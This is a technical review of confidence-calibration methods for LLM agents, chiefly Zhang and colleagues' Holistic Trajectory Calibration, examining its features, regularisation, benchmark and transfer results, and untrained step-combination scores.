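A weight on mean entropy is largely a weight on how long the agent's steps are. Zhang and colleagues compute the entropy H of a step from each token's share of the step's total confidence. They describe low entropy as "more focused", which would fit an entropy over the alternatives for one token. If a step has 100 tokens with equal confidence, H is ln 100, or 4.61, whether that confidence is 0.9 or 0.3. If half of the tokens have 0.99 and half 0.5, H falls slightly to 4.55. But if the step has 200 equally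 confident tokens, H rises to 5.30.

Some features repeat others by definition. "Spread" and "volatility" are both ρ, which produces four exact duplicates: one pair for the first step, one for the last, one for the mean across steps and one for the standard deviation. That leaves 44 distinct features, and seven of these follow from the rest:

- The two net changes equal the last-step average minus the first-step average.
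- The two mean changes equal the net change divided by S − 1, because the intermediate steps cancel out.
- The three ratios of standard deviation to mean in the dynamics family use values that are already in the stability family.

So 37 numbers determine all 48 features. The redundant features can still help, because logistic regression only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and cannot compute a ratio itself, but they make the weights harder to interpret.

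### No feature for errors or backtracking

HTC's input record includes the results of tool calls, but none of the 48 formulas uses them. HTC also does not count failed actions, repeated searches or reversed edits. In the run about Carrie Underwood's album, the timeout in step 2 and the misleading date on the news page could affect the score only through what the agent wrote afterwards, for example by making its next action longer or its tokens less probable.

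Step count is the one feature that HTC shares with the studies of coding agents, and it is one of 48.

Zhang and colleagues wanted features that work for any task, model or agent framework, which may be why HTC does not count errors. A rule that recognises a failed edit in one framework's log has to be rewritten for another, whereas token log-probabilities have the same form everywhere. However, HTC's features miss any error that does not make the model less certain of its words. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version with error counts added.

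### From 48 numbers to one probability

Logistic regression multiplies each feature f by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum z into a probability:

z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₄₈f₄₈

C = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The following calculation for the two example runs uses invented weights of 2 for last-step confidence, 6 for the smallest change, −1 for the normalised step count and 0 for every other feature, with b = −0.4.

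For the run with a dip, z = −0.4 + 2 × 0.95 + 6 × (−0.20) − 1 × 0.3 = 0, so C = 0.50.

Steady run: z = −0.4 + 2 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.025 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.35, so C = 0.79.

With these weights, a fall that is deeper by 0.1 lowers z by 0.6, which multiplies the odds of success by 0.55, whatever the other features are. If a fall were harmless in long runs but a bad sign in short ones, the model would need an extra feature combining the fall with run length to represent this, but a decision tree would not.

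The constant b lets the calibrator learn the base rate. If the penalty does not apply to b, training ends at a point where

Σ (Cᵢ − Yᵢ) = 0,

so the average forecast over the training runs equals their success rate. Part of any improvement over an agent's raw token probabilities may therefore come from b alone.

### Ridge, lasso and the training procedure

With 48 weights and a few hundred runs, logistic regression can fit accidents of the sample. The penalty discourages this, and its form distinguishes the two versions of HTC:

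- HTC-Full uses a ridge penalty, λ × Σ w².
- HTC-Reduced uses a lasso penalty, λ × Σ |w|.

The ridge penalty flattens out for small weights, so it shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and HTC-Full keeps all 48 features. The lasso penalty stays equally steep as a weight approaches zero, so a feature gets a nonzero weight only if a small weight would reduce the loss by more than it adds in penalty. Otherwise the weight is exactly 0 and the feature drops out.

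Ridge and lasso treat duplicated features differently. Suppose first-step spread, which appears twice, needs a total weight of 2 to fit the data. The ridge penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 (times λ) if the weight is split equally and 4 if it is all on one copy. Ridge therefore splits it, and each copy looks half as important as spread really is. The lasso penalty is 2 either way, so the division between the copies is arbitrary. Anyone who reads the weights as a diagnosis should first add the duplicates' weights together.

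In Zhang and colleagues' results, the average number of features that lasso keeps ranges from 4.8 on GAIA to 23.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It falls between 15 and 25 on only three of the eight benchmarks, though they write that lasso typically keeps 15 to 25 features. They also give this range as 50 to 70% of the 48 features, but it is 31 to 52%.

Both penalties also depend on the units of the features. To raise z by 1, a confidence of 0.95 needs a weight of about 1.05, while a count of 300 tokens needs only 0.0033, so the penalty would hardly limit the token count's influence. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether they did this. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* standardised its features using means and standard deviations from the training runs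 alone, so that no information from the test runs could leak into the calibrator.

For most benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues had one labelled run on each of 500 tasks. They split these runs into five groups of 100 with similar success rates and tested on each group a model trained on the other four. They tried 15 penalty settings between 0.001 and 50 and picked the one with the best combination of AUROC, Brier score and ECE across the groups. The chosen setting was usually between 1 and 5. They don't make clear whether they used the same runs to choose the setting and to compute the reported scores. If they did, the scores are too good, though probably only slightly, because they tuned only one setting. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* avoids this problem by choosing the setting using only the training runs.

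### Why a linear model for 500 runs

To produce each labelled run, an agent has to attempt a whole task, including the tool calls, and then its answer has to be judged. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed HTC for small datasets. With 400 training runs, a model with 48 weights and a constant has about eight runs per coefficient. GAIA has 165 tasks, of which 132 are used for training. That is fewer than three per coefficient, which may be why lasso keeps so few features there.

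They compare this with networks that read the raw sequence of log-probabilities, which have thousands of parameters and can nearly memorize a few hundred runs. They also argue that a linear model's weights show which signals matter and that a simple model transfers better to new tasks. The sample-size argument seems the strongest. The weights are readable, but how they are divided among correlated features has little to do with importance, as the duplicates show.

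A mathematical bound accompanies the argument from sample size. It limits how much worse a lasso calibrator can do on new runs than on its training runs. Let B be the sum of the absolute weights, R the largest absolute value of any feature, d the number of features and n the number of training runs. For the Brier score, with probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

B × R × √(2 ln(2d) / n) + 3 × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

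The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so extra features widen the bound slowly. But the bound is too loose to explain good results with a few hundred runs, so the case for a linear model has to rest on tests. With d = 48, n = 400, δ = 0.05 and B × R = 1, the bound comes to 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so even a calibrator with no training error would not be guaranteed to do better. And B × R = 1 is already restrictive, because it confines z to between −1 and 1 and the forecasts to between 0.27 and 0.73.

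### More information cannot raise the lowest achievable error

Zhang and colleagues also prove a proposition about the value of using the whole run. Let φ be the vector of 48 features and p the confidence of the last step. If p can be calculated from φ, then

E[Var(Y | φ)] ≤ E[Var(Y | p)].

Each side of the inequality is the lowest Brier score that any forecaster could reach with the information available to it. The best possible forecaster groups runs that look alike and predicts each group's true success rate. Its Brier score is the average variance of outcomes within the groups, which a finer grouping cannot increase. A similar inequality holds for log loss. The 48 features meet the condition because they include the average top-1 confidence of the last step.

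For example, suppose that every run ends with a confidence of 0.95, but confidence dipped along the way in half of them. Suppose also that 80% of the steady runs succeed, but only 40% of those with a dip. The best forecast from the last-step confidence alone is 0.6 for every run, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. Forecasting 0.8 for steady runs and 0.4 for those with a dip lowers the score to 0.20. If 60% of both groups succeeded, the best score would be 0.24 with or without information about the dip, so having it would not hurt.

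But the proposition assumes that both forecasters know the true success rates, whereas a calibrator has to estimate them. The table shows the expected Brier score on new runs when each forecaster uses the success rates observed in 20 labelled runs, ten steady and ten with a dip.

| | True rates known | Rates estimated from 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dips matter: last-step confidence only | 0.240 | 0.250 |
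| Dips matter: last-step confidence and dip | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| Dips don't matter: last-step confidence only | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| Dips don't matter: last-step confidence and dip | 0.240 | 0.264 |

When dips don't matter, the better-informed forecaster does worse, because each of the two estimates rests on only ten runs. An extra feature helps only if it improves the forecast by more than the error in estimating its effect worsens it. HTC has 48 features, and most of them may carry little information on any given benchmark. The penalty reduces the harm from estimation error but does not remove it.

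The proposition also concerns the best possible forecaster, which may use the features in any way, while HTC can only add them up in a logistic formula. The proposition therefore does not guarantee that HTC beats last-step confidence, and on AUROC it did not always do so. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, HTC-Full had an AUROC of 0.617, against 0.628 for last-step confidence after a simple rescaling.

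### Computing cost and access to log-probabilities

HTC adds almost no computing time to an agent's run. Zhang and colleagues report that extracting the features takes 2 to 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a run with 500 tokens, and under 10 milliseconds for 2,000 tokens. Training takes less than a second per fold, and scoring a run takes less than a millisecond. The stored features take about half a kilobyte per run, regardless of its length. HTC would be fast enough to update the score after every step, although the published version scores only finished runs. These figures exclude producing the labelled runs, which takes far more resources than the computation.

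The need for log-probabilities is a more serious restriction. Zhang and colleagues tested six models that provide them, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3.1, and cite Anthropic's Claude models as an example of models HTC cannot work with. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), which uses HTC-Full as a baseline for agents that operate websites, had to exclude Claude for the same reason. It did so for every method, so that all of them could be compared on the same runs.

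## How well Holistic Trajectory Calibration performed on familiar and new benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on held-out runs from the benchmarks used to train it and on benchmarks not used in training. On the familiar benchmarks, it ranked successes above failures moderately well. On the new ones, it often ranked them about as well, but its probabilities were very inaccurate.

### Eight benchmarks with one run per task

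Most of the tasks are questions with a short answer that a judge can mark right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 500 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts from several documents | 500 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps | 500 |
| MATH500 | High-school competition mathematics | 500 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning | 500 |
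| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 448 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Very hard questions from many fields | 500 |
| GAIA | Assistant tasks with files, websites and several tools | 165 |

GPQA is normally multiple-choice, but Zhang and colleagues removed the options to make it harder. The main tests used agents running on GPT-4.1 in smolagents, and further tests used GPT-4o and open models such as GPT-OSS-20B. None of the benchmarks involves repairing software, so the results cannot be compared directly with those for step counts in coding agents.

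These data contain only one run per task, so they don't allow a within-task AUROC to be computed. A score that measured only how hard each question was, and nothing about the attempt, could in principle produce every result below.

The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, perhaps on the same folds that Zhang and colleagues used for tuning. Even if the folds differed, HTC had a slight advantage over the rescaled baselines because the researchers chose its penalty setting using the three metrics they report, but chose the baselines' single parameter using log loss.

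The labels are least reliable where successes are rare. The judge disagreed with human experts 5 to 10% of the time. If it accepted 5% of the wrong answers on a benchmark where it marked 10% of all answers correct, nearly half of the answers it marked correct would be wrong. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how often the judge makes this kind of error.

### Results on familiar benchmarks

The table shows the results of HTC-Reduced, the lasso version. Always forecasting a benchmark's success rate p gives a Brier score of p(1 − p). The last column, calculated from the published Brier scores, gives the range in which p must fall for HTC to beat this constant forecast.

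| Benchmark | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | HTC beats a constant forecast if the success rate is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 | 8% and 92% |
| SimpleQA | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 | 17% and 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 | 13% and 87% |
| HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 | 24% and 76% |
| GPQA | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 | 31% and 69% |
| GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 | 37% and 63% |
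| StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 | 16% and 84% |
| HLE | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 | 10% and 90% |

HTC-Full, which keeps all 48 features, had a worse ECE and Brier score on every benchmark and a worse AUROC on all but StrategyQA (0.670 against 0.665). On GAIA its Brier score was 0.265, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. With a few hundred training runs, most of the 48 features seem to add more estimation error than useful information.

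### On HLE, a constant forecast does about as well

HLE has the lowest ECE in the table and the second-lowest Brier score, but also the lowest AUROC. If agents solve about 10% of the tasks, forecasting 0.1 for every run gives a Brier score of 0.09 and an ECE of about 0.

The published results allow a rough estimate of the success rate on HLE. If the confidence scores of successes and failures follow normal curves of equal width and the success rate is near 10%, even a perfectly calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.644 would improve on the constant forecast's Brier score by only about 0.002. HTC-Reduced's Brier score was 0.090, so the constant forecast would score at most about 0.092, which corresponds to a success rate of about 10%. HTC-Reduced was therefore at best slightly better than the constant forecast, and HTC-Full, at 0.098, was probably worse.

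The same arithmetic suggests success rates of a little under 40% on GPQA, about 70% on HotpotQA, 80 to 85% on SimpleQA, StrategyQA and MMLU-Pro, and about 91% on MATH500. These are estimates, not figures from Zhang and colleagues. A Brier score alone can't distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 80%, but the transfer results support the higher rates. A calibrator trained on HLE has an ECE of 0.55 to 0.75 on the five easier benchmarks, as it would if it predicted failure where agents mostly succeed. On these estimates, HTC-Reduced's Brier score beats a constant forecast's by at most about 0.03 on any of the seven benchmarks, and by less than 0.01 on StrategyQA.

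The base rate also matters for the individual cases that Zhang and colleagues present. For the wrong answer about the German folk song, from HLE, the last step had a confidence of 0.973 and HTC gave the run 0.052. A constant forecast of 0.10 would have made nearly the same correction. The wrong date for *Cry Pretty* is better evidence that HTC can pick out a bad run from among mostly good ones. It comes from SimpleQA, where about four in five runs succeed, and HTC gave it 0.110, whereas a constant forecast would have been about 0.8.

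### Temperature scaling has no intercept

Zhang and colleagues compared HTC with five scores that need little or no training:

- verbalized confidence;
- the average token confidence of the last step;
- the average token confidence of the whole run;
- each of the two averages after temperature scaling.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a confidence c by a positive number T, which is chosen to minimise log loss on labelled runs. The usual formula for a single probability is

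c′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(c / (1 − c)).

If c is above 0.5, z is positive and stays positive whatever the value of T. The folk-song confidence of 0.973 falls to 0.857 with T = 2 and 0.589 with T = 10, but no temperature brings it below 0.5.

Temperature scaling cannot move a forecast from above 0.5 to below it, which is a serious handicap on hard tasks. In the nine cases that Zhang and colleagues print, last-step confidence ranges from 0.707 to 0.973. If it is above 0.5 on nearly every HLE run, temperature scaling can at best lower the forecasts to about 0.5. At a success rate of 10%, that gives an ECE of about 0.4 and a Brier score of about 0.25, whereas always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09.

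HTC's logistic model has a constant term b, which can lower all forecasts at once. A fair comparison would give the baseline one too:

c′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

The simplest baseline in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* averages the token probabilities over the run and fits a slope and an intercept to that average. Zhang and colleagues report gains in ECE and Brier score on HLE and GPQA without such a baseline, so those gains reflect both the information in the 48 features and the knowledge that most runs fail.

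An intercept can greatly improve a score without adding any information about individual runs. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, using a Gemma 4 31B agent that nearly always stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They rescaled these confidences with a slope and an intercept and measured the change with a log score averaged over the steps of each run. The score improved by 5.67 nats (units of natural logarithm), or 43 standard errors, while AUROC fell by only 0.010. The confidences scored 5.66 nats worse than a constant forecast at the base rate before rescaling and 0.008 better afterwards, so replacing them with that constant would have achieved almost the whole improvement.

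AUROC avoids this problem because neither a temperature nor an intercept changes the order of the scores. On HLE, HTC-Full did worse than last-step confidence, while HTC-Reduced reached 0.644 against 0.628 for last-step confidence. With about 50 successes among 500 runs, the standard error of each figure is about 0.04, so HLE provides no good evidence that HTC ranks runs better than the last step alone. Zhang and colleagues' claim that HTC "consistently surpasses strong baselines in both calibration and discrimination" is therefore too strong for this benchmark.

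### Trained rivals, other models and another framework

On SimpleQA, Zhang and colleagues also compared HTC with five trained models. An LSTM (a recurrent neural network) and a small transformer took the raw sequence of token log-probabilities as input. A small neural network, a Gaussian process and XGBoost (which combines many shallow decision trees) used HTC's 48 features. HTC performed better than all five and varied less when labelled runs were scarce. The three feature-based models did better than the two that used raw sequences.

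The feature-based models are the more informative comparison, because they could represent interactions between features that logistic regression misses. With a few hundred runs, that flexibility did not help. Zhang and colleagues give the sizes of the sequence models as 4,000 to 6,000 parameters for the LSTM and 3,000 to 5,000 for the transformer, but the architectures they describe have about 21,000 and 73,000. Most of the transformer's parameters encode 2,000 positions in the sequence, with 32 numbers each. About 400 training runs are very few for networks of this size, so their poor results don't show that the order of the tokens contains nothing useful.

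HTC improved on the raw confidence scores for all six language models tested on SimpleQA. Of these models, GPT-4o's raw confidence ranked its runs most accurately, although its ECE was worse than GPT-4.1's. GPT-OSS-20B's raw confidence was especially poorly calibrated. HTC also improved the confidence scores on GPQA when the agent ran in OAgents, a framework with more elaborate planning and memory than smolagents. These tests show that HTC can be trained for different agents, but not that a calibrator trained on one agent works on another.

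### Step length is prominent among the useful features

Zhang and colleagues measured a feature's importance by the size of its weight in the lasso model. Across five repetitions on each of eight benchmarks, no feature ranked first more than five times out of 40. Position features, which describe the first and last steps, ranked first most often.

On SimpleQA, the important features were spread over the dynamics, stability and position families, while on GPQA they were mostly position features, especially those of the last step. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that a search task can go wrong at several stages, whereas the end of a long chain of reasoning reflects how the whole chain went. This is plausible, but the weights can't confirm it, because lasso divides weight among correlated features partly by accident.

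At least 15 of the 40 first places went to features that depend largely on how much the agent wrote: five to the variation in tokens per step, four to mean entropy, four to last-step entropy and two to mean tokens per step. The entropy features are included because entropy as HTC computes it grows with the number of tokens in a step. A good part of HTC's success may therefore come from the same kind of information as a simple step count provides.

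Overall, lasso selected more features from the dynamics family than from any other, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that changes in confidence between steps are indispensable. But 19 of the 48 features are dynamics features, so this family would probably come first even if lasso selected at random.

### Pooling seven benchmarks raises AUROC to 0.843

To find out what each family contributes, Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from all the benchmarks except GAIA and trained calibrators on all 15 combinations of the four families.

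| Features | Number | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four families | 48 | 0.843 | 0.147 | 0.033 |
| All except structure | 43 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0.043 |
| All except stability | 38 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0.042 |
| All except dynamics | 29 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| All except position | 34 | 0.840 | 0.149 | 0.048 |
| Stability only | 10 | 0.828 | 0.155 | 0.036 |
| Position only | 14 | 0.823 | 0.156 | 0.037 |
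| Dynamics only | 19 | 0.794 | 0.170 | 0.034 |
| Structure only | 5 | 0.783 | 0.173 | 0.054 |

In their text, Zhang and colleagues attribute the best single-family AUROC, 0.828, to dynamics, but their table lists that figure for stability. They also write that no family is marginal. But removing any one family lowers AUROC by at most 0.003, which is less than the results' standard deviation of about 0.013, so each family looks dispensable when the other three are present.

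HTC's pooled AUROC of 0.843 is puzzling because it is higher than the AUROC on any individual benchmark, where scores ranged from 0.617 to 0.816. Even the five structure features, which only count steps and tokens, reached 0.783.

This is probably because the features reveal which benchmark a run comes from, such as MATH500, where agents mostly succeed, or HLE, where they mostly fail. Given the success rates estimated above, a forecaster who knew only a run's benchmark would reach an AUROC of about 0.81 and a Brier score of about 0.15 on the pool. HTC with all 48 features scored 0.843 and 0.147.

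Zhang and colleagues' plot of the features supports this explanation. It places runs with similar features close together, and the GPQA runs are clearly separated from the SimpleQA runs.

The Brier scores provide a further check that doesn't depend on estimated success rates. Separate HTC-Full calibrators for these seven benchmarks had an average Brier score of 0.142. The pooled calibrator, with the same 48 features, did slightly worse, at 0.147. Its AUROC was still higher than that of any of the seven separate calibrators, because pooling made the ranking problem easier.

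The pooled ECE of 0.033 may also understate the miscalibration on individual benchmarks, because overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that averaging over all trajectories in their own agent runs hid overconfidence that appeared only at later stages.

### Rankings transfer better than probabilities

For the transfer tests, Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. The table compares six of these transfers with direct training on the target benchmark. All the results are for HTC-Reduced.

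| Training benchmark → target | ECE: transfer | ECE: direct | AUROC: transfer | AUROC: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

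The calibrator trained on SimpleQA, without any labelled HotpotQA runs, did at least as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA. The two benchmarks have similar feature distributions, and in both the agent searches for facts and combines them into a short answer.

When Holistic Trajectory Calibration was trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on HLE, it ranked runs as well as when it was trained directly on HLE, but its probabilities were off by 0.504 on average. It gave an average forecast of about 60% for an agent that solves about 10% of HLE tasks.

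Both facts follow from the form of the logistic model. The weights on the features determine the order of the runs, and the constant b sets the overall level of the forecasts. Training on MMLU-Pro, where about 85% of runs succeed, puts that level far too high for HLE. Subtracting the same number from every run's log-odds would correct the level without touching the order. Here is the effect of subtracting 2.6, which moves a forecast of 0.60 to 0.10, on two invented runs:

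| | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| More promising run | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Less promising run | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The order of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. The uncorrected scores are good enough for picking the ten least promising answers to check by hand, but a user who accepted every answer with a score above 0.5 would accept mostly wrong ones.

The 400 or so labelled HLE runs used in direct training therefore contributed almost nothing to the ranking. Their main effect was to adjust the calibrator for HLE's difficulty. A much smaller labelled sample could have done that, since 50 runs are enough to estimate a 10% success rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

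The difference in success rates is a simpler explanation for the weak transfer to HLE than the one Zhang and colleagues give. They attribute it to differences in reasoning, since MMLU-Pro questions are multiple choice and HLE questions require complex planning. But if that were the cause, the calibrator should also have ranked the HLE runs badly, and it didn't. Success rates alone don't explain the result on GPQA, where the SimpleQA calibrator's AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.629.

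These examples are fairly typical of the 56 pairs of different benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues publish GPT-4.1 results. On average, transfer lowers HTC-Reduced's AUROC from the 0.72 achieved with direct training to 0.66, which preserves about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. It raises the average ECE from 0.07 to 0.24. Ranking also transferred better than calibration on GPT-4o's runs. The calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro ranked GAIA runs unusually well, with an AUROC of 0.790, but had an ECE of 0.321.

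A calibrator can still give reasonable probabilities when success rates differ between benchmarks. The HotpotQA calibrator had an ECE of only 0.129 on HLE, even though the estimated success rates of the two benchmarks are about 60 percentage points apart. Evidently, the features of the HLE runs led it to forecast much lower chances of success. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why HotpotQA's weights had this effect and MMLU-Pro's did not, and it would be hard to know in advance which calibrator to trust.

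HTC-Full can also have a low ECE on a new benchmark without being able to tell successful runs from failed ones. Trained on SimpleQA and tested on MATH500, it had an ECE of 0.093 but an AUROC of 0.473, slightly worse than guessing. Agents succeed on most tasks in both benchmarks, so its forecasts were close to the overall success rate on MATH500, which kept the ECE low. HTC-Reduced reached an AUROC of 0.627 on the same transfer, probably because lasso had dropped features that predicted success only on SimpleQA.

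### The General Agent Calibrator on GAIA

The General Agent Calibrator (GAC) is meant to remove the need to choose a training benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the seven other benchmarks together, then applied it to GAIA without using any labelled GAIA runs. They chose GAIA because the features of its runs lie partly outside the range found in the training data.

| Score on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
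|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step confidence, not rescaled | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| HTC-Full, trained on GAIA | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.620 |
| HTC-Reduced, trained on GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| GAC-Full | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| GAC-Reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

GAC-Reduced has the lowest ECE, a result featured in the study's abstract and conclusion. However, its Brier score of 0.245 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for every run would score. Direct training gave a better Brier score (0.233) and AUROC (0.686), using fewer than five features on average compared with GAC-Reduced's 30.

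The lead in ECE is also small for a test with 165 runs. If the runs were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecast could have an ECE of up to about 0.1 by chance, so 0.118 and 0.142 are hard to tell apart. The standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues report, 0.006 and 0.010, measure how much the result changed when they repeated the training and don't include the uncertainty from having only 165 tasks.

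If last-step confidence was too high throughout, its ECE of 0.382 and Brier score of 0.375 on GAIA imply that at most about 39% of the runs succeeded. Forecasting the actual success rate for every run would then give a Brier score of 0.238 or lower, which is better than the GAC's. This is a demanding comparison, because the GAC had no access to GAIA's success rate. By the estimates above, about two thirds of its training runs succeeded, and forecasting that rate for every GAIA run would have given a Brier score of about 0.31. The GAC did considerably better, so its features must have indicated that GAIA runs were less likely to succeed. It seems more useful for estimating the overall level of difficulty than for predicting the outcomes of individual runs.

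Training on seven benchmarks may not have been necessary. In Zhang and colleagues' complete transfer results, an HTC-Full calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro alone had an ECE of 0.126, a Brier score of 0.249 and an AUROC of 0.650 on GAIA. It was slightly better than GAC-Full on all three metrics, with about a seventh of the training data. However, their summary figure for transfer from reasoning benchmarks to GAIA is poor, with an ECE of 0.258, and nobody could have known beforehand that MMLU-Pro was the right benchmark to pick.

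## Untrained scores: token probabilities, repeated runs and self-assessment

A trained calibrator needs labelled runs, which are hard to collect. Scores that need no training can come from the agent's token probabilities, agreement among several runs of the same task, or the agent's assessment of its own run. They often rank runs better than chance, but in a comparison across five models, counting the turns in a run did about as well as most of these scores.

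### Product, minimum and mean

Token probabilities and stated confidences can give one number per step, so scoring the whole run requires a rule for combining these numbers. The table applies three common rules to invented runs.

| Confidence in each step | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 19 steps at 0.95, one at 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
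| 40 steps at 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The product of the step probabilities is the chance that every step succeeds, if the steps are independent. It falls as a run gets longer even when no step looks doubtful, so it partly reflects the number of steps. The minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step. The mean can stay high despite a very doubtful step if many others score well.

Oh and colleagues show that many published methods use some version of these rules, and describe the rules as the sum, maximum or weighted average of the steps' uncertainties. If uncertainty is the negative logarithm of a probability, the sum corresponds to the product of the probabilities, the maximum to the smallest probability, and the unweighted average to the geometric mean.

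The average was tested on Tau2-Bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer. For GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks, scores from token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66, and stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69. The 0.66 came from Kimi-K2.5 on telecom, where the agent succeeded 96.5% of the time, so it is based on only about four failures.

Another option is to use only the last step's token confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this ranked runs slightly better than the whole-run average on SimpleQA (0.699 against 0.692) and clearly better on Humanity's Last Exam (0.604 against 0.551), but worse on GPQA (0.614 against 0.649).

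### Retries break the subgoal bound

The argument for using the product comes from Zhang and colleagues' model of independent subgoals, in which the chance of success is the product of the subgoals' probabilities and can't exceed the smallest of them. The product formula requires independence, but the smallest probability is an upper limit even without it, because success on all the subgoals can't be more likely than success on any one.

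Neither result holds if a run can succeed despite a failed step. Suppose a database call works half the time and the agent may try it three times. The chance that at least one call works is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If each call counts as a step, the minimum of the three step probabilities is 0.5 and their product is 0.125. Each retry lowers the product even though it raises the chance of success.

How much this matters depends on how many steps a repair takes. Lin and colleagues ran two small models on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. They used an expert planner to measure how far the agent was from its goal after each step. In about 60% of the episodes with an error, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before its first error. Yet only 8 to 10% of the episodes with an error succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the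 steps spent undoing the damage, although harder games may also have caused both the errors and the failures.

### Calibrated steps can give a miscalibrated run

Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of calibration. Let Y_t be 1 if step t achieves its own local goal, and let c_t be the confidence in that step. Step-level calibration means that

P(Y_t = 1 | c_t = p) = p for every p.

Let R̂_t be a forecast, made after step t, that the whole task will succeed. Trajectory-level calibration means that

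P(Y = 1 | R̂_t = r) = r for every r, separately at each t.

Their first proposition is that the product of the step confidences may be miscalibrated for the run even when each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. For example, two steps might depend on the same fair coin. If both succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated in both cases, but the product is 0.25, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

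For two steps, the missing quantity is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The second proposition extends this to longer runs. Let p_k be the overall success rate of step k, R_{k−1} the chance that all earlier steps succeed, and q_k the success rate of step k when they do. Then the product of the p_k differs from the chance that all steps succeed by at most

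|q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|,

where

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1}).

Here ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and a run with no errors before it. The last factor grows as error-free runs become rarer. With p_k = 0.95 and ρ_k = 0.1, the difference is 0.005 when 95% of runs have been error-free so far, but 0.029 when only 36% have. The total quickly becomes too large to be a useful bound. In a 20-step example, Lin and colleagues find that it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13.

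In ALFWorld, steps did depend on one another. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a predicted error-free rate of 0.490, but the observed rate was 0.622. At 50 steps, the predicted rate was 0.139 and the observed rate was 0.274. Multiplying underestimated the error-free rate because an agent that had avoided errors was more likely to keep avoiding them.

Overconfidence can easily outweigh this effect. If an agent reports 0.95 confidence in each of 20 independent steps but succeeds at only 90% of them, the product is 0.36, while the true chance that all 20 succeed is 0.12. Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated questions with known answers. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over the whole chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, the dependence term was about a tenth the size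 of the term for compounded overconfidence.

The problem with multiplication would disappear if a step counted as successful only when the run could still be completed after it, because the run would then succeed exactly when every step did. But nobody can observe, while the agent is working, whether a step meets this definition, and estimating that is the same problem as estimating the run's chance of success.

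### Checking calibration at every step

Lin and colleagues' trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) measures calibration during a run. It pairs the forecast after each step with the final outcome of the run, pools all the pairs and computes ECE as usual.

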